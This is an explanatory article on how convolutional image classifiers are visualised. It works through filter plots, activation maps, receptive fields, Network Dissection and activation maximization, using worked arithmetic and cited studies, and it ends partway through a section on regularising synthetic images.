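# How convolutional networks are visualised: filters, activations, activation maximization, t-SNE, saliency maps and Grad-CAM

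## What does a convolutional network compute, and what is there to look at?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a neural network, used mainly for images, that slides small blocks of learned numbers over a picture, layer after layer. In an image classifier, the last layer gives a score to each category on a fixed list, and the category with the highest score is the network's answer. During training, an algorithm compares the network's answers with the labels on about a million photographs and corrects the numbers a little at a time. Measuring how often the trained classifier is right is much easier than working out from its tens of millions of numbers why it is right or wrong.

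Visualisation methods turn some part of that computation into a picture. The standard methods, most of which date from 2008 to 2017, include plots of filters and activations, activation maximization, t-SNE, saliency maps and Grad-CAM. Research on Vision Transformers, a later design that cuts an image into patches, started from the same methods. They all use a few quantities that arise between the pixels and the scores.

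### From pixels to feature maps

A colour photograph of 224×224 pixels reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers in all. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, and each filter is a small block of weights. Place a filter over one corner of the image, multiply each weight by the number beneath it, add up the products and write down the sum. Then move the filter one step and do it again, until it has covered the whole image. (Each filter also has a bias, a constant that joins every sum. The example below leaves it at zero.)

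Here is the arithmetic for one 3×3 filter on three patches of a grey-scale image, where 0 is dark and 1 is bright:

```
filter        patch A      patch B      patch C

-1  0  1      0  0  1      1  1  1      1  0  0
-1  0  1      0  0  1      1  1  1      1  0  0
-1  0  1      0  0  1      1  1  1      1  0  0

response         3            0           -3
after ReLU       3            0            0
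```

On patch A the brightness steps up towards the right, so the three bright pixels are multiplied by the three weights of 1 and the response is 3. On the uniform patch B the left and right columns cancel at any brightness, so the response is 0. Patch C is the mirror image of A and gives −3. The filter therefore detects one sort of vertical edge, dark on the left and bright on the right. Strictly speaking, the operation is cross-correlation, because convolution in mathematics flips the filter first. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) note in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* that the two are interchangeable when the filter is learned.

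The last line of the example applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation, and adding layers would gain nothing. After ReLU, however, patch C gives the same output as a blank wall, so the network needs another filter, with the signs reversed, to detect edges from bright to dark.

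A filter's responses at all positions form a grid called a feature map, or channel. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps, which are the input to the next layer. A 3×3 filter in that next layer spans all 64 maps, so it has 3×3×64 = 576 weights. It applies a separate 3×3 slice of weights to each map and adds the 64 results to give one number per position. Only the first layer's weights apply directly to colours.

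A feature map has ⌊(i + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1 entries along each side, where i is the width of the input, k the width of the filter, s the stride (the number of pixels the filter moves at each step) and p the number of zeros added at each border. With a 3×3 filter, a stride of 1 and one zero at each border, an input 224 pixels wide gives a map 224 entries wide.

Every entry in a feature map is computed with the same weights. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) introduced AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers and 60 million parameters that won that year's contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Its first layer has 96 filters of 11×11×3 weights and produces 96 maps of 55×55 entries. The lecture notes for Stanford's CS231n course, *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*,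 calculate that this layer needs 34,944 parameters with shared weights, but would need over 105 million if each of the 290,400 entries had its own. Sharing also makes a feature map easier to interpret, because a bright spot anywhere in the map means that the same pattern occurred at the corresponding place in the image.

### Deeper layers cover more of the image

Some of the convolutional layers have a pooling layer between them. The usual kind, max-pooling, divides each feature map into 2×2 squares and keeps the largest number in each, which halves the width and height. A square containing 0, 3, 1 and 0 becomes 3, regardless of how the numbers are arranged. Small shifts of the object therefore affect later layers less, but the exact position of the pattern is lost.

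Pooling also widens the receptive field of later layers, which is the area of the input image that can affect one entry of a feature map. With 3×3 filters, an entry in the first layer depends on 3×3 pixels. An entry in the second layer depends on 3×3 entries of the first, and therefore on 5×5 pixels, and an entry in the third depends on 7×7 pixels. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built the VGG networks on this observation, using 3×3 filters and, in the best versions, 16 to 19 layers of weights. Three stacked 3×3 layers cover the same area as one 7×7 layer, but they use 27 weights instead of 49 for each pair of input and output channels and apply ReLU three times instead of once.

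The field of a whole network follows from a simple rule: each layer adds (k − 1) times the product of all earlier strides. For VGG-16, the 16-layer network with 3×3 filters throughout, the rule gives these values:

| Place in VGG-16 | Size of each map | Receptive field in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| After the 1st pooling layer | 112×112 | 6×6 |
| After the 2nd | 56×56 | 16×16 |
| After the 3rd | 28×28 | 44×44 |
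| After the 4th | 14×14 | 100×100 |
| Last convolutional layer | 14×14 | 196×196 |
| After the 5th pooling layer | 7×7 | 212×212 |

By the last convolutional layer, a single entry can depend on most of a 224×224 photograph. In deeper networks, the receptive field becomes larger than the image. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced ResNet, which reaches 152 layers by adding the input of each block of layers to its output, y = F(x) + x. Without these shortcuts, a 34-layer network had a higher training error than an 18-layer one. In *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) worked out how to compute the receptive field when a network has several paths from input to output, as ResNet does. The *receptive field* page of their code library lists 483 pixels for the 50-layer ResNet and 1,507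 for the 152-layer one.

Pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually influence the output more than pixels near its edge, though the outer pixels still have some influence. In a row of five pixels beneath two stacked filters of width 3, the middle pixel reaches the output by three paths and each outermost pixel by only one. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) proves that in many cases the influence falls off from the centre like a Gaussian, so the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. Any method that lays a late feature map over the photograph and reads off a location relies on this concentration, because the theoretical fields are too large to identify a location.

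Like many other sources, *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual account, in which the first layer responds to edges and blobs of colour and later layers respond to general shapes and parts of objects. Researchers arrived at this account largely by using the visualisation methods themselves, so it can be no more reliable than those methods.

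### Class scores and probabilities

After its last pooling layer, VGG-16 has 512 maps of 7×7 entries. Three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, reduce these 25,088 numbers to 4,096, then 4,096 again, then 1,000. ResNet instead averages each of its last feature maps to a single number and applies one fully connected layer. Both networks produce 1,000 scores, called logits, one per class. The outputs of a fully connected layer don't correspond to positions in the image, so the last convolutional layer is the latest point at which the network still has a map of the image.

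A class score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores S into probabilities P that add up to 1:

P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σ exp(S(k)), where the sum runs over all classes k.

Suppose there are only three classes and the scores are 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 1 for car. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If a change to the image lowers the cat score to 1 and leaves the other scores the same, the probability of dog rises to 96.5%, even though the evidence for a dog hasn't changed. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) visualised the class score rather than the probability in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

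Researchers developed and tested the visualisation methods largely on AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, which differ considerably in accuracy. AlexNet's top-scoring class is wrong for 41.8% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 28.5% for VGG-16 and 23.4% for the 101-layer ResNet (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016, *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*).

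### Gradients, for weights and for pixels

The computation described so far runs forward, from the image to the scores. Several of the methods also work in reverse, using the gradient. The gradient of an output with respect to an earlier number is the ratio of the change in the output to a small change in that number. In the worked example, raising the top right pixel of patch A from 1 to 1.1 raises the response from 3 to 3.1, so the gradient for that pixel is 1. The gradient is −1 for a pixel in the left column and 0 for one in the middle column. For a single filter, before ReLU, the gradient with respect to the pixels is the filter itself.

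ReLU makes the gradient depend on the image. The response on patch A is positive, so ReLU passes on any small change. The response on patch C is −3. Changing a pixel slightly might move it to −2.9 or −3.1, but the output after ReLU stays at 0, so all nine gradients are zero. A zero gradient means only that small changes have no effect; a large enough change to patch C would raise the response above zero.

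Backpropagation computes gradients through many layers. It works from the output back to the input, multiplying the effect of each step by the effect of the one after it and adding the results where a number affects the output along several paths. If a later layer multiplied the rectified response by 2 and added it to the dog score, the gradient of that score for the top right pixel of patch A would be 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. ReLU passes the gradient back only where its input was positive, and max-pooling passes it only to the entry that supplied the maximum. For convolution, Dumoulin and Visin write the forward step as multiplication by a matrix C, mostly zeros, which in their example turns the 16 pixels of a 4×4 image into 4 responses. The backward step multiplies by the transpose of C, which turns 4 gradients into 16.

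Training uses backpropagation to find the gradient of the error with respect to every weight, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. The response in the example is a sum of products of weights and pixels, so we can also hold the weights fixed and use backpropagation to find the gradient of the response with respect to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues did this for a complete classifier, using a single backward pass to find the gradient of one class score with respect to every pixel of a photograph.

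### Two questions about a network

Here, a unit is any single response a researcher chooses to study: one entry of a feature map, a whole feature map or a class score. Researchers can ask what a unit responds to in general, across all possible images, or what in a particular image produced a particular output. Simonyan and colleagues drew this distinction in 2013, when they contrasted a synthetic image of a class, which is "not specific to any particular image", with a map computed for one photograph.

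The answers can differ. Suppose a classifier gives a high dog score to a photograph of a dog on a lead. A synthetic image that maximises the dog score might contain muzzles, fur and leads, but it would not show which of them mattered in this photograph. A heatmap, which rates how important each region of the photograph is to the score, might highlight the lead. But it would not show what the network relies on in the thousands of dog photographs without a lead.

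Grün and colleagues instead sort the methods by procedure. Some methods alter the input and record what changes, some work backwards from an activation to the pixels, and some construct an image that produces a chosen activation. This order suits the software library they were building. For someone trying to interpret a picture, it is more useful to sort methods by the question they are used to answer, because the same computation can serve different questions. For example, activation maximization and saliency maps can both start from the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels. Activation maximization uses the gradient to alter an image repeatedly, while a saliency map displays it once.

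| Method | Input | Output | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter plot | The weights of one filter | A small picture of the weights | General: which pattern does this filter match? |
| Activation plot | One image | The feature maps of a layer | Single image: where does each filter respond, and how strongly? |
| Activation maximization | A chosen unit | A synthetic image | General: what input makes this unit respond strongly? |
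| t-SNE | A layer's vectors for many images | A scatter plot with one point per image | General: which images does this layer represent alike? |
| Saliency map | One image and one class score | A value for every pixel | Single image: which pixels, if changed slightly, would alter the score most? |
| Grad-CAM | One image, one class score and a layer's feature maps | A coarse heatmap | Single image: which regions support this score? |

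Two rows of the table need qualification. A feature map describes the response to one image, but collecting the images that activate a unit most strongly begins to show what the unit responds to in general. t-SNE describes a whole layer, but only for the images someone chose to include, while activation maximization describes a single unit. Filters and activations can be read directly once the network is trained and an image has passed through it. The other four methods each require further computation, for which the researcher must make additional choices.

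## What can be read directly from filter weights and activations?

### First-layer filters as pictures

A first-layer filter has one weight for each colour value it covers, so it can be displayed as a small image. AlexNet's 11×11×3 filters become colour images 11 pixels wide. Because weights can be negative but brightness can't, the usual display rescales each filter so that its lowest weight becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The earlier 3×3 edge filter, with columns of −1, 0 and 1, then appears as dark, grey and bright columns.

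The picture looks like the patch that excites the filter most, and this holds for every first-layer filter. The response is a sum of products, w·x. Among all patches x with the same sum of squares, the response is largest when x is proportional to w. (AlexNet and VGG-16 receive pixels with the average training image subtracted, so x can have negative entries too.)

*AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, shows all 96 of AlexNet's first-layer filters. Many contain edges or stripes at a particular angle and spacing. Others contain blobs of colour, in which one colour raises the response and its opposite lowers it. The striped filters resemble Gabor filters, which are waves that fade out from the centre under a bell curve. A Gabor filter with vertical stripes of spacing λ has the form exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²) · cos(2πx/λ).

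These pictures reveal little that is specific to AlexNet. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) report in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that networks trained on natural images, with or without labels, all tend to learn Gabor-like filters and colour blobs in the first layer. Any other result makes researchers suspect a software bug or badly chosen settings. Notes on a 2016 Stanford lecture, CS231n's *Understanding and visualizing ConvNets*, extend this to almost any algorithm that learns features from images. The one exception they give is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most and produces plain sinusoids.

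Yosinski and colleagues also tested how far early filters depend on the task. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to classify the other half. With one or two copied layers, accuracy stayed close to the 62.5% of a network trained only on that half. The early filters were therefore interchangeable, at least between two similar collections of photographs, so a picture of them can't explain why one network recognises dog breeds and another furniture.

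Pictures of first-layer filters are more useful for finding faults. A well-trained network normally has smooth filters, while speckled ones can mean that training stopped too early or that the penalty on large weights was too weak.

### How pictures led to changes in AlexNet

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used visualisation to look for faults in AlexNet, the best network of the day. Their retrained copy came within 0.1 percentage points of the published error on the validation images. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between, and some were "dead". Zeiler and Fergus also projected second-layer activations back to pixels. The resulting images contained false patterns, known as aliasing, which they traced to the first layer's stride of 4.

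Aliasing occurs when samples are too far apart for the pattern they record. If a photograph contains stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, a filter that moves 4 pixels at a time stops at positions 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, which lie 0, 4, 3, 2 and 1 pixels into the stripe cycle. Its responses form a slow wave that repeats every 20 pixels, although the photograph contains no such wave. At a stride of 2, the filter takes two and a half samples per cycle, which is enough to record the true spacing.

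Zeiler and Fergus therefore made the filters smaller and halved the stride. The new first layer had more distinctive filters and fewer dead ones, and the aliasing disappeared from the second layer. Classification improved as well. In the table, top-5 error is the share of photographs whose correct class is not among the five highest-scoring classes.

| | AlexNet, retrained | Revised network |
|---|---|---|
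| First-layer filters | 11×11 | 7×7 |
| Stride in the first layer | 4 | 2 |
| Top-1 error, validation images | 40.5% | 38.4% |
| Top-5 error, validation images | 18.1% | 16.5% |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filter size and stride, because the revised network also had full connections in its third, fourth and fifth layers, where AlexNet, split across two graphics processors, had only partial ones. A blind search over filter sizes might have found the same improvement. Still, the pictures suggested a specific fault and a remedy, and the revised network did better.

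Images of the filters during training also showed that a few in the first layer had grown so strong that they dominated the rest. Zeiler and Fergus therefore capped each filter's root-mean-square weight at 0.1, a step they call crucial.

### Why the pictures stop at the first layer

Each of the 64 filters in VGG-16's second convolutional layer has a 3×3 grid of weights for each of the first layer's 64 maps, so displaying them all takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 grids. The last convolutional layer, with 512 filters over 512 maps, would need 262,144.

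The number of grids is a smaller problem than the difficulty of interpreting them. If the 17th grid of a second-layer filter has one bright square, the filter's response rises when map 17 is strong at that position. To work out what this means for the photograph, a reader has to know what map 17 responds to, and then combine that with the answers for 63 other maps.

The brightness of a grid of filter weights is partly arbitrary. Multiplying the weights and bias of first-layer filter 17 by 10 makes its map ten times as strong after ReLU. Dividing every second-layer weight on that map by 10 then cancels the change, so the network gives exactly the same output for every image, but map 17 now looks unimportant in the pictures of the second layer. Judging how much a map matters therefore requires both the weights on it and its typical strength, which depends on the images.

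According to the CS231n notes, filter weights beyond the first layer can also be plotted, but they are harder to interpret. The usual approach for these deeper layers is to run images through the network and look at the activations instead.

### Activation maps

An activation map is a feature map displayed as a grey-scale image, with bright points where the filter responds strongly. A typical display shows all the maps of a layer side by side for one photograph. For a late layer, the software often enlarges a map to the size of the photograph and overlays it in colour. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, neighbouring entries are 16 pixels apart in the image, so any smooth outline in the enlarged map comes from interpolation between them.

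The brightness scale also affects what a reader sees. If one map peaks at 40 and another at 0.4, they look equally strong when each has its own scale, but on a common scale the weaker map is almost black. A weak map can still be important, for the same reason that a small weight can.

Early in training, activation maps tend to be blurred and bright all over. As training continues, they usually become sparse and localised, with zeros at most positions and the remaining activity in a few spots. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*, counted the zeros in each layer of AlexNet and VGG-16 over ImageNet's validation photographs. The share of zeros generally rose with depth but fell at each max-pooling layer, because pooling discards the zeros in any square that contains a positive number.

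VGG-16's late layers had more zeros than AlexNet's. Yu and colleagues took this as a sign that VGG-16 is better at removing irrelevant information. A count of zeros alone can't establish that, because it doesn't distinguish a filter that ignores the background from one that misses part of the object.

A map that stays at zero for many different images suggests a dead filter. A single black map is not enough evidence, since a filter that responds only to bicycle wheels should output zeros for a photograph of a lake. One common cause of dead filters is a learning rate that is too high, because a single large training step can push a filter's bias so far down that its sum is negative at every position of every image. ReLU then outputs only zeros and, as with patch C in the earlier example, passes back a gradient of zero. Training can no longer correct the filter's weights, so it usually stays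 dead.

A bright spot in one map is just as ambiguous. If a map is bright over a dog's face, the filter may respond to dog faces, to any face, to fur, to two dark spots on a light background, or to whatever is in sharp focus. Any of these would produce the same bright spot. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, add that a filter in a late layer usually responds to a mixture of patterns, such as the head and the tail of an animal.

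The strongest map may not be the one that matters for the answer. In one photograph that Zeiler and Fergus examined, the strongest map in the fifth layer responded to lettering on a car, but when they slid a grey square over the photograph, the classifier was most affected when the square covered the wheel.

### The images that excite a unit most

Comparing many images removes some of this ambiguity. Researchers run a large collection of photographs through the network, record the highest value of one feature map for each photograph, and sort the photographs by that value. They then crop the region around the highest value in each top-ranked photograph and look for what the crops have in common.

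For each of a random selection of feature maps, Zeiler and Fergus printed the nine crops from ImageNet's validation photographs that activated it most strongly. The second layer responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, and the third to text and textures such as mesh. Maps in the fourth layer were more specific to a class, responding to features such as dog faces and birds' legs. Those in the fifth responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in widely varying poses. Much of the usual description of what each layer detects comes from grids like these.

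The element shared by a map's crops isn't always obvious. The nine crops for one fifth-layer map seemed to have little in common. Zeiler and Fergus printed a projection of the activation back to pixels beside each crop. These projections showed that the shared element was the grass in the background, so naming the unit after the foreground objects would have been wrong.

One reason for such mistakes is that a crop usually covers the whole theoretical receptive field, which is larger than the area that actually affects a unit's activation. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured this smaller area in two networks with AlexNet's architecture. One was trained on ImageNet and the other on 2.4 million photographs from the Places collection, covering 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries.

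For each unit, they selected the photographs with the highest activations out of 200,000. They made about 5,000 copies of each photograph and covered a different spot in every copy with a random patch of 11×11 pixels. If covering a spot changed the unit's activation a lot, that spot mattered. They mapped these changes for each photograph, centred each map on the position of the peak activation, and averaged the maps.

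| Layer | Theoretical width in pixels | Measured width, scene network | Measured width, ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st pooling layer | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| 2nd pooling layer | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| 3rd convolutional layer | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| 4th convolutional layer | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| Last pooling layer | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

In the last pooling layer of the scene network, the measured field is 37% of the theoretical width and therefore about 14% of the area. This fits the Gaussian fall-off derived in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Field sizes vary considerably between units within a layer, with a standard deviation of about 20 pixels in the last one. The method measures the field only on the images that activate each unit most strongly, and a unit may draw on a different area when its response is moderate.

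Zhou and colleagues then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to name the units. For each unit, workers saw the 60 images that activated it most strongly, with everything outside the active region masked. They described the common theme in their own words and marked the images that didn't fit. A unit's precision is the share of images that did fit. Around 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%.

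In the last pooling layer of the scene network, many of the themes were objects, although the network had been trained without object labels. Workers identified 15 units for buildings and six for different types of lamp. The number of units per object correlated more strongly with how often the object was the best clue to the type of scene (0.84) than with how common the object was (0.54). But 115 of the layer's 256 units did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues note that the network may also represent scenes by textures or parts.

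### Network Dissection: a score in place of a name

Naming units by eye is slow, and two people may choose different words. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human judge with a formula. They assembled a dataset called Broden from several collections in which people had already outlined objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel. It also has labels for colours, textures and kinds of scene. The method tests each unit against every concept in four steps:

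1. Run all the images through the network and find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset.
2. Enlarge each of the unit's activation maps to the size of the labels, and mark the pixels at or above the threshold. Call the marked area M.
3. For a concept such as "lamp", take the area L that people have labelled as lamp and compute the intersection over union, IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|. Both sums run over all images that have labels of the relevant kind.
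4. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

Suppose a unit's marked areas contain 500 pixels, the lamps contain 1,000, and 200 pixels are in both. The union has 500 + 1,000 − 200 = 1,300 pixels, so the IoU is 200/1,300 = 0.15. That is fairly high for this method, even though 60% of the marked area lies outside any lamp. To pass the cut-off of 0.04, the unit would need an overlap of only 58 pixels, or 12% of its marked area. A label is therefore much less informative without its score. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off alters the number of detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable.

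The size of a concept also limits the score. If a concept covers 20% of the pixels and a unit's marked area covers 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.5/20 = 0.025, even if every marked pixel lies within the concept. So the fixed threshold favours concepts that cover small areas.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images per unit from an AlexNet trained on scenes and asked whether a given phrase described most of the highlighted patches. They tested only units for which people had already agreed on a description. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The gap is widest in the first layer because Broden's colour and texture labels don't describe most of its patterns well.

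With a score, researchers can compare layers and networks by counting how many different concepts have at least one matching unit. In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the first two layers and more objects and parts appeared in the fifth, which supported the usual account of depth. ResNet had units for the most concepts, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) later applied the method to a VGG-16 scene classifier and matched units in its last convolutional layer to 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

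Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that random mixtures of units looked as meaningful as single units, which raised an objection to studying units one at a time. Bau and colleagues used the score to test this objection. A layer with 256 maps gives a vector of 256 numbers at each position, and each unit is one axis of that vector space. They multiplied the vectors in AlexNet's fifth layer by a random rotation matrix Q, which turns every number into a mixture of all 256. The next layer can undo this by multiplying by the transpose of Q, so the rotated network classifies exactly as well as the original. But the rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts, so single units are more meaningful than random mixtures, at least for the concepts in Broden.

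### What lies below the threshold and outside the dataset

The top nine crops, the top 60 images and the top 0.5% of positions all show only a unit's strongest responses. A unit might output 10 for lamps and 6 for any other round, bright object. With a threshold of 9, it would look like a perfect lamp detector, but the next layer also receives the 6s, and round, bright objects may be much more common than lamps.

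Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined the full range of AlexNet's activations for the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly, about 720 per class. If 50 of the 60 images that activate a unit most strongly belong to one class, the unit's precision is 83%. But a threshold that admits only those 60 images captures just 50 of the class's 720, a hit rate of 7%. Lowering the threshold captures more of the class but also admits photographs from the other 999 classes. A false-alarm rate of 1% would admit about 7,200 of them, ten times as many as the class contains.

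Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold that best separated each unit's class from the rest. Even the most selective units had a low hit rate, a high false-alarm rate or both. So did units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier work had called object detectors, and they concluded that such networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers. For AlexNet, the evidence is stronger against detectors of single classes than against detectors of broader categories, because ImageNet has separate classes for many breeds of dog, and a unit that responded to every dog would score badly on each breed.

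Top images and scores also depend on the image collection. If every photograph shows a dog, the top nine will be dogs, whatever else the unit responds to. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit that matches a recognisable concept will score poorly if Broden lacks that concept. The unit may also be given the closest label available. For example, the method labelled one unit in AlexNet's fourth layer "chequered", while people had called it a window detector.

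In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of collection matters. They applied Network Dissection to the same 18-layer ResNet twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, both of which are part of Broden. Of the 123 units they labelled, 60 received very different labels. One unit was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal, and another changed from "tent" to "bus". Some of these differences might arise because a unit responds to several unrelated things, but the label from one collection usually scored below 0.04 in the other.

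Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that this happens because the collections contain different mixes of images. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. They recommend using a collection that resembles the network's training images. This makes the labels more relevant to the photographs the network was built for, but features that always occur together in those photographs will still occur together in the collection. Covering parts of an image, as Zhou and colleagues did, can separate features that lie side by side, but not the colour of an orange from its texture, because every patch that hides one also hides the other.

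## How is an image made that excites a chosen unit?

Activation maximization constructs an image by searching the space of possible inputs for one that strongly activates a chosen unit. Unlike top-ranked photographs, the result can show patterns that no one has photographed. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in their 2009 paper *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* and applied it to hidden layers of networks trained without labels. Simonyan and colleagues then applied it to the class scores of an ImageNet classifier.

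### Moving the pixels up the gradient

The algorithm is short:

1. Keep all the network's weights fixed.
2. Start from an image x, usually random noise or a blank.
3. Run x through the network and record the unit's response a(x).
4. Use backpropagation to find the gradient of a(x) with respect to every pixel.
5. Move each pixel a little in the direction that raises the response: x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x, where η is the step size.
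6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a set number of times, then display x.

Researchers choose the number of steps. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) use 1,000 in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) used 2,560 in *Feature Visualization* and found that the images kept improving with many more steps.

A deep network's response has many local peaks, and gradient ascent climbs towards one near the starting point. The result therefore depends heavily on the initial image, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), so researchers often show several runs for one unit. Olah and colleagues also added a term to the objective to reward differences between the runs. For one unit in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer classifier, a single image suggested that the unit responded to the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. Some of the varied images had no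 eyes, which suggested that it responded to fur texture instead. One of the photographs that excited the unit showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

For a class c, Simonyan and colleagues looked for the image I that maximises

S(c) − λ‖I‖²

where S(c) is the class score, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squares of all pixel values, and λ sets the price of large values. Their network received pixels with the average training image subtracted, so they started from an image of zeros and added the average back at the end.

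Simonyan and colleagues used the score before softmax because the probability also rises when other scores fall. In the earlier example of the dog, the cat and the car, with the original scores, the gradient of the dog probability is 0.115 with respect to the dog score and −0.102 with respect to the cat score. Removing catlike features is therefore almost as effective as adding doglike ones. When they tried the probability, they got less distinct images. Olah and colleagues did too, but suggested another possible reason, which is that softmax may make the optimisation harder.

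### A linear unit gives back its filter

For a single filter before ReLU, the answer needs no search. The response is w·x, so the objective is w·x − λ‖x‖². Its gradient is w − 2λx, which is zero at

x = w/(2λ).

For a two-pixel image with filter w = (3, −1) and penalty weight λ = 0.5, the optimum is (3, −1), the filter itself. Gradient ascent from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.5 approaches it through (1.5, −0.5), (2.25, −0.75) and (2.625, −0.875). If λ is 0.25, the optimum is (6, −2), the same pattern at twice the contrast. Without a penalty, the contrast grows indefinitely.

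*Trustworthy Machine Learning* reports the same outcome for real filters, with regularised optimisation producing images nearly identical to them. So for a first-layer filter, activation maximization shows nothing that a plot of the weights doesn't. It becomes useful in deeper layers, where the weights don't apply to pixels. There the gradient changes with the image, so each step adds a slightly different pattern.

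### Why a deep network gives noise

Without further constraints, gradient ascent on a deep network soon produces a very high response and an unrecognisable picture. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reports confidence above 99.99% for such images. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) lists the usual faults as extreme pixel values, copies of common motifs with no overall arrangement, and structured high-frequency patterns, in which brightness alternates every few pixels. Photographs contain much less of this rapid variation than of gradual changes across the image.

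Part of the explanation is the number of pixels. Over short distances a network behaves almost linearly, so small changes add up. Suppose the gradient has an average size of 0.001 for each of the 150,528 input numbers. Shifting every number by 1, on a scale of 0 to 255, in the direction that raises the score would then raise it by about 150, although nobody could see the difference in the image. This also helps explain adversarial examples, photographs altered imperceptibly so that a classifier gets them wrong.

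But this doesn't explain why the patterns are so fine. Olah and colleagues attribute much of the fine detail to pooling and to convolutions with a stride above 1, though they call the causes only partly understood. A filter of width 3 that moves two pixels at a time across a row of seven pixels produces three responses. If every weight is 1 and each response has a gradient of 1, the pixels receive gradients of 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 1, because neighbouring filter positions overlap at the third and fifth pixels. Each step of gradient ascent adds this alternating pattern to the image.

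Yosinski and colleagues also hypothesise that the network's weights may make the gradient favour fine patterns. In the first layer of networks like AlexNet, the five edge filters with the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90 over ImageNet's validation photographs, compared with 5.4 for the five finest. For both kinds to contribute equally to a second-layer unit, say 9 each, the weights would have to be 0.1 for the coarse filters and 1.67 for the fine ones. An extra 1 from a fine filter would then raise the unit's response about 17 times as much as an extra 1 from a coarse one. They present this as tentative because it treats a filter's average activation as typical of its whole range.

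### Penalties, blurring and clipping

Any remedy has to exclude some images, and so rests on an assumption about what a natural image looks like. Yosinski and colleagues applied up to four operations between the gradient steps:

| Operation | Effect on the image | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Decay | Multiplies every pixel by slightly less than 1 | No pixel is far more extreme than the rest |
| Gaussian blur | Averages each pixel with its neighbours | Neighbouring pixels are similar |
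| Clipping by size | Sets the weakest pixels to zero | The pattern fills only part of the image |
| Clipping by contribution | Sets to zero the pixels that affect the response least | Anything the unit doesn't need should be absent |

Decay has nearly the same effect as Simonyan and colleagues' penalty on ‖I‖². To clip pixels by contribution, one could measure each pixel's effect exactly by deleting it and running the network again. That is too slow, so Yosinski and colleagues estimated the effect by multiplying the pixel by its gradient.

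They then tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that gave recognisable images in different styles. The one they judged best used very weak decay, a blur of width 1 every fourth step and no clipping. Because they chose the settings by looking at the pictures, the result also reflects what people find recognisable.

Blurring removes real edges along with the noise. A gentler alternative is the total variation penalty, which adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The penalty is 1 for both the row 0, 0, 1, 1 and the row 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, so a sharp edge is penalised no more than a gradual slope. For the row 0, 1, 0, 1, it is 3. The penalty therefore favours images made of fairly uniform areas with few boundaries.

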